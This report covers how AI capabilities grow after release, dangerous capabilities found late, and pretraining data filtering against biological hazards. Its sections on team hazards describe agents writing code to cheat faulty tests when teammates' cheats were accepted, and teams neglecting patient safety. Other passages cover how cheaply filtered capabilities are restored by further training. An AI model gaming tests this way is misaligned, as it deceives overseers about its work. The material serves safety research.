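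These are some of the 2023 estimates:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to use tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
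| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| An agent that plans, remembers and retries | More than 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Further training on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science and engineering tests, more than 67 on mathematics tests | About 10% | Unchanged |

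Davidson's group took these figures from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single one. Many are lower bounds, because the group knew only that the improved model had beaten some larger one. The gains are also narrower than those from actually adding training compute, which helps with almost everything. They also combine unpredictably. When researchers added majority voting to the cleaned scientific text, the gain rose to more than 2,000 on two mathematics tests but only to more than 6 on two tests of science and engineering.

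The largest later addition was reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through a problem at length before answering. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated its compute-equivalent gain at roughly 10. On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's o1 performed as well as GPT-4o would have with about 9 times its training compute, although reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the compute used. For Claude models, estimates ranged from 1 to 100, and about half the gain came from longer reasoning during use. Epoch AI had to guess which older model each reasoning model came from. About 10% of the benchmarks it checked showed essentially no improvement.

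### What larger budgets reveal

By 2026, testers were measuring how much they miss when they give a model too little computation. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran models on hacking exercises with token budgets from small to very large. Models solved about 8% of the exercises only after using at least 10 million tokens. AISI also estimated how long a task, measured in hours of skilled human work, each model could complete 80% of the time. For the best models, this time horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million.

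The number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows roughly in proportion to the time a person would need, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed a simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models also gained more from large budgets than older ones, so progress over the previous year looked about 60% faster when the researchers measured it at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

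The tests in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) used deliberately simple methods: a larger budget, automatic summaries of earlier work when the model's memory filled up, and permission to submit up to 999 answers. Better scaffolding might have revealed more capability. But an attacker with only one chance would gain less than a model allowed to resubmit hundreds of times.

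The benefit of a scaffold is hard to separate from the benefit of the extra computation it uses. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), a scaffold that had OpenAI's Codex agent stop and report its difficulties used more computation than the plain agent in every comparison, which may explain part of its advantage. But there is a theoretical reason to expect scaffolds to help beyond adding computation. A model that answers briefly can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence, while a scaffold can call it repeatedly and keep track of a long search. Assuming a conjecture in complexity theory, *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves that some scaffolds can do what no model restricted to short reasoning can. In its experiments, models trained to work without the scaffold performed worse than scaffolded models of the same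 size, though larger models and longer reasoning could narrow or close the gap.

The gains also depend on which model writes the scaffold. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), scaffolds that stronger models wrote for GPT-5.4-mini helped it more than those it wrote for itself. A model may therefore improve after release because someone else has released a better one. But the best of these scaffolds exploited regularities in the benchmark, so they would probably help less with a messy real task.

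Some gains are small. *TasteVal* (2026) tested how well Claude Opus 5 runs AI research experiments at maximum reasoning effort. A more elaborate scaffold made it 1.38 times as compute-efficient but cost 53% more. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so the scaffold may not have helped.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

In 2026, researchers discovered that AI models could find mathematical flaws in cryptography, the methods that keep online data private. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes two attacks that the company developed with Mythos Preview, a model it had already launched.

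One attack was on the Advanced Encryption Standard, a widely used cipher that scrambles data in repeated rounds. Cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds. In its first runs, Mythos Preview hardly tried, and reported that nobody could improve on the known attacks. A researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible and need a good deal of prompting, and Claude then rewrote its own scaffold to search for new ideas. After the researcher pointed it at a harder version, with 7 of the full 10 rounds, it worked for three days with only three more substantive messages, none containing any mathematics. It found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best known one. The work used a billion output tokens and cost about $100,000. A tester who had stopped after the first runs would have recorded that the model could not find such an attack.

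The other attack was on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. Several copies of the model worked on it for about 60 hours. One copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but another worked out how to use it. The attack cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. Neither attack threatens any system in use.

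Later discoveries did concern systems in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some current cryptography, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The newer standards designed to resist quantum computers are not affected. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had told the government that progress was much faster than expected. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computation, and the government asked them to pause the work.

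The companies made these discoveries after the design freeze and before release. They have not published the exact dates, so outsiders cannot tell how long after training the discoveries came. The companies already knew about this kind of hazard, since they were testing for it, but they had underestimated how soon it would arrive. Testing before release gives defenders time to change their systems. But even if a company deleted the model, its researchers would still know about the weaknesses, and someone could steal their notes.

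### Hazards that belong to a team

A model tested thoroughly on its own can still behave differently among other agents, much as two stable chemicals can react when mixed. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past a test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

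When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Without changing the model's weights, Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, each marked accepted or rejected by an automatic check. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The agents in those teams came up with the cheats themselves, so some problems may have been easier to cheat on, which would exaggerate the difference. Vaid also ran a cleaner comparison by planting the records. With one accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time instead of 9%, and gpt-5.6-terra 58% instead of 17%. For gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments, the rate was 96% instead of 44%. Its starting rate was already high, probably because the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid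 gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, so the wording of the instructions caused part of the hazard.

Rejecting the cheat only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw unlabelled work from six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Every agent in those networks followed the rule on the next problem.

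The hazard also depends on which model is in the team. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid tested only programming problems and planted the first cheat in most experiments, so it is unclear how often such an outbreak would start in ordinary use.

Teams can also neglect safety when no agent cheats. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but it could not meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average would be $1,445. The experiment measured which goal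 the agents would sacrifice.

The researchers compared one agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the team's share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models on this task, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others.

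Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent attends to its own part and leaves the whole to others. Teams were less likely to test the complete program, to notice that it would harm patients, or to try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference, though they explained the recommender results less well. All five models were Claude models. Even within that family, a developer could not have predicted the size of the gap from tests of a single agent or from the gap on the other task.

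### The argument from late discovery

Cases like these support an argument that developers cannot eliminate hazards early:

1. A developer can deliberately remove a hazard by design only if somebody has named it before the freeze.
2. People discover some dangerous capabilities only after the freeze.
3. Nobody could have named those capabilities earlier.
4. Therefore, developers cannot design them out.

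Developers have to name a hazard, but they do not have to name every capability. A bungalow built to prevent falls on the stairs also prevents stair accidents that nobody has thought of. Similarly, leaving a whole subject out of the training data might prevent abilities that no tester has tried to measure.

There is strong evidence that people discover capabilities late, but it is much less clear that nobody could have named them earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had cryptography on their lists, and reward hacking was a familiar hazard long before Vaid's experiments, but they lacked a good estimate of its size or of the conditions that would bring it out.

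Earlier knowledge might not have helped with cryptography. Anthropic sees the cryptographic attacks as an application of the same abilities that have let models solve open problems in mathematics. Developers want to keep those abilities, as they do the programming skill behind cyberattacks, no matter how early they discover the hazard.

The argument also covers only one model at a time, because a developer that discovers a capability late in this year's model will know about it before the freeze of next year's. This helps little if the developer has already published the weights, or if the capability has already produced something dangerous.

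A narrower conclusion holds despite these objections: to rely on a low test score, whether from an earlier model or the finished one, a developer needs some limit on how much the capability could still grow.

### Training a model for the worst case

One way to find a limit is for the developer to make the improvements before release. The developer trains a copy of the model to do as well as possible on tasks that stand in for the dangerous one, gives it good tools and a large budget, and tests it. OpenAI did this in 2025 before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Even after being trained for biology and hacking, the model scored below o3, an OpenAI model already in use that the company had not rated High in either area.

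A developer can afford this test. Davidson and colleagues found that further training typically uses less than 1% of the compute of the original training, which would be under $2 million for a $200 million run. Outsiders with the weights can also afford the further training, so the test is realistic.

A worst-case test covers only capabilities that the developer has named, can represent with practice tasks and can improve with known techniques. A test run in 2023 would have missed the roughly tenfold gain from reasoning training, which OpenAI first released in late 2024. Such tests also miss scaffolds written by stronger models that don't exist yet. The resulting limit therefore holds only for a certain period, and the developer has to repeat the test when methods improve.

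The test also needs a trained model, so the result comes too late to change that model's pretraining. A developer can get an earlier warning by training the previous model for the worst case before finalizing the next model's design. The results give a better starting point for a forecast than the previous model's ordinary scores.

### Adding a safety margin

Engineers commonly allow for unknowns by building a structure stronger than their calculations require. Davidson and colleagues propose a similar "safety buffer" for AI, in which a developer introduces protections while a model's measured capability is still below the dangerous level.

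Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it can complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person 10 hours. A test with 2.5 million tokens gives a time horizon of 2 hours, but on AISI's figures, the same model would reach about 14 hours with 50 million tokens, seven times as long. With a safety factor of 3, the developer would have set the alarm at 3.3 hours and missed the danger. A factor of 7 would have put the alarm at 1.4 hours, low enough for the 2-hour result to trigger it.

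The developer has to choose the factor before knowing the gain. Past gains can guide the choice, but newer models benefit more from extra computation, so a factor based on older models will tend to be too small. The factor also has to differ between subjects. AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, so a sevenfold allowance for computation would be excessive there.

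A margin suits capabilities that grow gradually and that testers can already measure. It does not work for a score of zero, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. It also does not reliably cover rare failures. Schwarzer and Niekum showed that forecasts made from common prompts can be far too low, so a developer has no sound basis for setting the margin. The sepsis and recommender results show the same difficulty for teams, since an allowance of 3 points would have been right for one task and far too small for the other.

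Large margins make developers treat many harmless models as dangerous. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from more than 100 participants in an AI safety conference, lists better quantitative risk assessment as an open problem, partly because it would reduce the need for such margins. The buffer also mostly determines when to add controls. To use it to eliminate hazards, a developer would have to apply it to the forecast at the freeze, where it has to cover forecast errors as well as later gains in capability.

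### Knowledge the model cannot reach

Prompts and scaffolds can rearrange and extend what a model knows, but they do not contain the results of an unpublished experiment. If a harmful task depends on those results, and the model neither learned them nor can look them up, better scaffolding should not be enough for it to do the task. This would give a developer a limit on the model's capabilities that holds even for scaffolds nobody has written yet.

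Some indirect evidence supports this. Extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, as in programming and mathematics, and reasoning training did little to improve guesses about where a photograph was taken. But these results do not directly test the effect of missing knowledge, because a model that has every fact it needs can still stop improving if it gets no feedback.

The cryptography results show where the limit fails. No document contained the attack on HAWK. Mythos Preview found it by reading the published research, reasoning about the mathematics, running calculations and checking the answer. A mathematical weakness follows from the public description of the system, so a model that reasons well enough can find it. The same applies to a flaw in a program whose code the model can read.

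Biology is partly different, because nobody can deduce from general principles exactly how a particular organism will behave in a laboratory; someone has to observe it. This reply therefore covers only hazards that depend on specific observations rather than general reasoning, and only if the model can't get those observations through search, documents a user supplies, or experiments it can direct. It also limits only what scaffolding can do, because further training can restore the missing knowledge.

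### Designing the team

None of these limits covers a hazard that appears only when agents work together. A developer can train a single model for the worst case and still not know what nine copies of it will do together. Whoever assembles the team can still act on such hazards after the model's design is frozen, because the team has its own design stage and its arrangement can be changed without any training.

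Of the several arrangements Srinivasan and colleagues tried, the most reliable combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and authorized to change any part of it. This brought teams back to the level of a single agent on the sepsis task, but left Claude Opus 4.6 about 8 points short on the recommender. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

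In Vaid's experiments, a warning from an honest agent in the team's chat was less effective when the record had already marked the cheat as accepted. Despite the warning, 82% of agents then cheated, compared with 20% when the record did not label the cheat. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, which would keep the false approval out of the record, though the experiments did not test this.

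A model's developer does not control how customers arrange their agents, so it cannot remove these hazards for everyone. It can, however, test teams of agents before release, giving them a record planted with a cheat that was accepted, and it can choose training that makes its model behave more like Claude Opus 5.5 did.

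## Deciding what to leave out of the training data

Some harmful tasks depend on facts that a model cannot work out or look up. A developer can try to keep these facts out of the model by filtering the training data, which is the closest AI equivalent to choosing a different raw material.

A developer who filters data goes through six steps:

1. Define the target domain, which is the knowledge the model should lack, and the retained domain, which is the knowledge it should keep.
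2. Build a classifier, a program that scores each document for how likely it is to belong to the target domain.
3. Set a threshold and remove every document that scores above it.
4. Pretrain the model on what remains.
5. Test the model on both domains, preferably alongside a second model trained on everything.
6. Measure tamper resistance, meaning how much further training it takes to restore the missing capability.

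The first three steps come before the design freeze, and each requires the developer to know something about the hazard. The tests come after the freeze, so until then the developer has to rely on results from smaller or earlier models.

### Defining the target

"Biological weapons" is too vague for a computer to search for, so the developer has to specify which facts and techniques would help someone make one, without including all of microbiology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of dual-use biology written by experts. The questions cover knowledge that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless by itself. The test comes with 24,453 documents on the same subjects.

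Using harmless substitutes for dangerous material lets researchers publish their work, but a filter built for the substitute may not remove the dangerous material itself. Nobody has measured how closely a model's score on WMDP-Bio follows its ability to help with a real weapon. Defining what to remove is also expensive. The WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and a developer would need comparable expert work for every other hazard on the list.

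### Finding the documents

O'Brien's group searched in two stages so that most documents needed only a quick check. A language model first extracted characteristic terms, such as "pathogen", from the 24,453 documents, and a simple program looked for those terms in the training data. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of them and passed without further checks. A small language model, which the team had trained on 198,184 labelled examples, then judged the rest. This second stage used less than 1% of the computation used to train the main model, and the whole search took about a day and a half on 80 chips.

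This step depends on advance knowledge because the classifier learns from labelled examples. Experts had already sorted the biology documents into hazardous and ordinary, and a classifier trained on their choices flags documents that resemble the hazardous ones. It is unlikely to flag a document about a danger unlike any in the examples.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six methods of recognizing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They did this work at Anthropic. The cheapest method searched for names on a list, and the most expensive asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each document against written rules. They scored most of the methods with a measure called F1:

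precision = hazardous documents flagged / all documents flagged

recall = hazardous documents flagged / all hazardous documents

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 0.96, and a much smaller model trained for the task scored 0.94. Running Sonnet on the entire training set would have cost too much, so the researchers used the small model. They also tried having Sonnet recheck the documents that the small model flagged. Filtering with the small model alone reduced the trained model's score on harmful knowledge, but when Sonnet's check was added, the score was slightly higher than with no filter.

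The researchers suspect that their test documents were unrepresentative of real web pages. They had no labelled web pages, so they used documents that Claude wrote in answer to harmful and harmless exam questions.

A high F1 can also mislead because hazardous documents are rare. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of hazardous documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On a test set that is half hazardous, its F1 is 0.97. In a training set of a billion documents, of which 100,000 are hazardous, the classifier would flag 95,000 hazardous documents and about 10 million harmless ones. If all the flagged documents were removed, more than 99% of them would be harmless, and 5,000 hazardous documents would remain in the training set.

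### Setting the threshold

A lower threshold lets fewer hazardous documents through but removes more harmless ones. O'Brien's group released models trained with several settings. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed documents that the classifier considered more likely hazardous than not, which made up 0.94% of the pretraining documents. The group normally used 0.0105, which removed documents that the classifier gave at least about a 1% chance of being hazardous. Their strongest filter skipped the classifier and removed everything that the term search had flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those for mid-training.

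To set the threshold well, a developer would need to know how many leftover documents are enough to teach the model a fact. The answer probably changes with the size of the model, and it also depends on how widely the fact has been published. If a filter has an independent 95% chance of catching each document, it will completely remove a fact stated in three documents 86% of the time. A fact stated in a hundred documents will almost certainly survive in a few. Filtering should therefore work best on rare, specialized knowledge.

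### What filtering does to a model's knowledge

Chen and colleagues pretrained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples in each. They tested them on questions from WMDP. Each has four possible answers, so a model that guesses scores 25%. The unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%. Their headline result, a reduction of a third, counts only the part above chance:

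without filtering: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above chance

with filtering: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above chance

reduction: 1 − 5.8 / 8.7 = 33%

Each score has a margin of 0.4 points. If the two errors ran in opposite directions, the true reduction could be as small as 25% or as large as 41%. The filtered model showed no significant loss in prose, code, natural science or general knowledge.

The unfiltered model had learned very few of the answers to begin with. If it had learned some and picked the rest at random, its score of 33.7% means it had learned about 12% of them, and the filtered model's 30.8% means about 8%. The experiment shows that a filter can remove part of a small body of knowledge, but it is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a model that would otherwise learn most of the answers.

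O'Brien's group trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They first had to repair the test, because always choosing the longest answer earned a score of 46%. In one version they kept only questions whose answers other models could not guess from the options. In another, the model rated each answer separately and so could not compare them. The results were:

| Filter | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
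|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Term search only, throughout training | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Term search for pretraining, both stages for mid-training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

By the same calculation as before, the two filters removed 42% and 50% of the above-chance score on the multiple-choice version. When the models rated answers separately, one filter removed 84% of the above-chance score and the other removed all of it. Some of the remaining multiple-choice score may reflect skill at taking tests.

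The filtered and unfiltered models scored between 47% and 54% on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Removing documents about pathogens can hardly have caused a spread that wide, so differences of a point or two in general knowledge between these models probably mean little.

Further training on Wikipedia articles did not raise the filtered models' scores on the hazardous subjects. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after pretraining to disrupt how a model processes harmful text.

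### Facts supplied in the prompt

A model that never learned a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien's group wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models trained on filtered data, with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The models performed well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it complements filtering, but none of the safeguards withstood further training combined with supplied text.

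How much this matters depends on where the text comes from. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if an ordinary search finds the dangerous passage, a person could read it without the model, so the model may add little. That argument is weaker for an agent that can collect fifty papers, reconcile them and plan the next experiment.

### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering has worked less well against bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which researchers removed toxic and other harmful text. After safety training, the models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien's group suggests that filtering works better on detailed scientific knowledge because that knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or comply with a harmful request. This hypothesis fits the finding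 by Tice and colleagues that adding examples of good AI behaviour did more than deleting text about AI.

The group also tried replacing knowledge with falsehoods by having Claude rewrite the biology documents with errors and adding the rewritten versions to the training data. The models later learned the real subject slightly more slowly, but the false documents often raised their test scores, perhaps because the models learned from them what such questions look like.

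### Filtering single tokens

A dangerous sentence may appear in an otherwise harmless document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from scattered phrases in English web pages. A filter that works on whole documents must either discard the whole page or keep the phrase. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead.

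Their models were too small to show dangerous capabilities, so they used medicine as the target domain and biology as the nearest part of the retained domain. They labelled tokens with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They chose 600 medical features of an open Google model and labelled a token medical if at least two of them responded strongly. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that also responded, to cover whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". This was too slow for an entire training set, so they trained a small classifier to imitate the labels.

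In one version of the method, the model reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. In the stronger version, a placeholder replaces them. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured the effect as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with the placeholder. When developers increase data in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so a slowdown of 7,000 means that a model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text about as well as one trained on unfiltered data with about 20 million. No model in the comparison was that small, so the exact figure probably depends on extrapolation. Still, the models failed in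 obvious ways. They scored near chance on two medical exams, and one generated the claim that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

The slowdown grew with model size. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of removing virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language also grew with size, in models with up to 5 billion parameters. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens mainly because the unfiltered models improve faster. A larger filtered model may still know more about the target domain than a smaller one. A widening gap therefore doesn't establish that a model stays below a dangerous level, which is what a developer needs to know about a hazard.

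Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages that filtering misses, or from a few examples in its prompt. All of these studies used models far smaller than the leading ones.

When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can make up for a poor classifier if the model is large enough to learn the retained domain from the remaining data, but it reduces general performance somewhat. Roland's group found that filtering is also less effective when only part of the hazardous data is labelled, which is probably the normal situation for a real developer.

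A better filter would remove the text that teaches the capability, which may differ from the text that mentions the subject. *Bergson* (2026) presents software for estimating which text teaches it. In a test on biosecurity material, removing the most influential 10% of tokens raised a model's loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. Like other influence estimates, Bergson's can improve only the next model's filter.

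Another worry was that a model ignorant of a subject could not learn to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

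### Protein models as a cleaner test

Protein language models train on sequences of amino acids instead of words, and biologists use them to predict a protein's structure or the effect of a mutation. Nobody can say exactly where the dangerous part of biology begins in text, but proteins are easier to sort because databases record which organism each one comes from. A developer can remove every protein that a database attributes to a virus, and can also search for close relatives of those proteins.

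*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tests data filtering on models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. All the models had the same design and trained on about 315 billion tokens. The paper compares each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size on three tasks: filling in hidden amino acids, predicting the effects of mutations, and predicting which parts of a folded protein touch.

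Filtering reduced performance mainly on viral proteins. On the first task, performance on non-viral proteins hardly changed at any model size. On the second, the researchers measured the correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, between the models' predictions and laboratory results. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered model and by 0.071, about a third as much, in the filtered one. For non-viral proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both. On the third task, the filtered model with 3 billion parameters lost 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and gained 0.6 on others.

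But the averages hide large differences between virus families. Retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the drop in performance on the first task in the largest model, and on the second task they were the only family with a clear drop. The unfiltered models had also performed best on retroviruses, so their scores had further to fall. Performance on some other families hardly changed. A developer worried about one of those families would have learned little from the average, which is a reason to test each hazard separately.

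The group also measured how much a wider filter adds. Their narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the database entries. Their widest removed all viral proteins and their relatives, 4.8%. In the model with 650 million parameters, removing 42 times as many entries increased the effect on loss only about 1.6 times, from 0.102 to 0.161. The narrower filters mostly affected the viral families they removed, so they are precise but give little protection against a virus that nobody put on the list.

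Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and chose a type of model that is fairly poor at viral proteins even without filtering. They measured how well the models predict biological data, and there is no accepted way to convert those measurements into a risk of harm.

### What it costs to restore a capability

Filtering training data eliminates a hazard only if further training doesn't restore the capability. To test this, O'Brien's group trained their filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of text about the hazardous subject in 10,000 steps. Existing safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as the best alternative in the study.

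Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100. O'Brien's group reported that the training needed to do this took about 17 hours on two chips. Maiwald's group take that to mean the total for all four runs, which makes a full-scale run close to 10 chip-hours, or $50 at $5 per chip-hour. The estimate would be about three times as high if each run had taken 17 hours, but the shorter time is consistent with the amount of computation required. Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 305 million tokens takes about 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million = 1.3 × 10^19 operations, which would take one chip 10 to 11 hours at the speed Maiwald's group assume for their own models.

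The protein models were no more durable. The filtered 3-billion-parameter model regained its performance at filling in viral sequences with $47 to $79 of computing. Regaining its ability to predict mutations cost about a third as much. The restored models became slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but that would matter little to an attacker.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the released genome model Evo 2, found that a similar range of computing time was needed. Evo 2's developers had excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. In some cases, less than one chip-hour of further training restored the model's ability to model excluded sequences. About 29 chip-hours raised the correlation between its mutation predictions and laboratory results from 0.034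 to 0.164, approaching the level of a model trained without such a filter. The model improved much less on viruses less closely related to those in the added data, and in one case not significantly, so an attacker needs data reasonably close to the hazard itself.

These prices don't include the cost of data. O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting it may be the real obstacle, since it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts, and that actual weapons information would be harder to obtain than the harmless substitute they used. Data on viruses is easier to get because most of the relevant sequences are public. An attacker also needs to know how to train a model, although that gets easier as AI agents get better at it.

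In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue that much or all of the tamper resistance *Deep Ignorance* measured in filtered models may have come from something other than the missing data. If they are right, a developer can't assume that a capability will be slow to return because documents were left out of the training data.

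### Does the cost rise with model size?

Rathi and Radford found that larger models need less retraining, as a share of pretraining, to regain medical knowledge. Maiwald's group found that this share rises with size in protein models, but the two results conflict less than they seem to.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, mainly studied ways to suppress knowledge during pretraining, but they also measured plain document filtering at four sizes. Medicine was again the target. The last two columns below follow from their figures, with about 20 pretraining tokens per parameter:

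| Parameters | Tokens needed to restore medical loss | Share of pretraining tokens | Compute to restore, relative to the smallest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 0.006% | 1 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 0.003% | 1.8 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 0.001% | 4.3 |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 0.0005% | 7 |

The number of tokens barely changed. The share fell because the larger models had trained on more data, and the compute rose because larger models use more compute per token. Whether filters appear to become weaker, stay equally strong or become stronger with model size therefore depends on whether one measures the share, the tokens or the compute.

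Maiwald's group gave every model the same amount of pretraining data, so differences in that amount could not have made their share fall. Restoring the first task took 0.29 to 0.44 × 10^18 operations at 150 million parameters, 4.1 to 4.6 × 10^18 at 650 million, and 14 to 24 × 10^18 at 3 billion. From 150 million to 650 million parameters, total compute rose by much more than compute per token, so the larger model needed more tokens. It is unclear whether the 3-billion-parameter model needed more still. It uses 4.1 times as much compute per token as the 650-million-parameter model, so with the same number of tokens it would have taken about 17 to 19 × 10^18 operations, which is within the measured range.

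The results still differ on the number of tokens, which rose in the smaller protein models but stayed flat or fell slightly in the language models with document filtering. With token filtering, Glarou and Jaggi's figure rose from 160,000 to 230,000, but they used a stricter filter for the largest model. The studies differ in subject, kind of model and filtering method, any of which could explain the different results.

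An attacker who downloads a model does not pay for its pretraining, so the cost of restoring it as a share of the pretraining cost is irrelevant to them. They pay the absolute cost, which rose with model size in both Maiwald's and Glarou and Jaggi's measurements but would have to rise a great deal to matter. If the number of tokens stayed constant, a model 100 times as large as the biggest protein model would cost roughly 100 times as much to restore, or about $8,000.

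### Can a filter spare useful science?

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that dangerous and beneficial knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, so no filter can separate them cleanly. It proposes marking hazardous sentences during training instead, so that the model learns which ones to refuse. The model then retains the hazardous knowledge along with the useful knowledge.

Anthropic has come to doubt filtering for similar reasons, despite its encouraging experiment in 2025. According to a member of its safeguards staff, removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons changed what models could do relatively little. Broader filters gave mixed results, and making a model unhelpful for weapons work would probably have required removing so much biology and chemistry that scientists would lose a useful tool. The company also expected models to rely increasingly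 on their own research. It preferred classifiers that check prompts and answers, which it can update when somebody finds a way around them.

A member of the *Deep Ignorance* team has replied that Anthropic did not publish enough to judge this. The result could depend on how carefully the company built the filter, what it replaced the removed documents with, and whether it tested recall or the ability to carry out a project. In *Deep Ignorance*, replacing flagged documents with other biology texts prevented most of the damage to the models' ordinary biology knowledge, which stayed at roughly college level.

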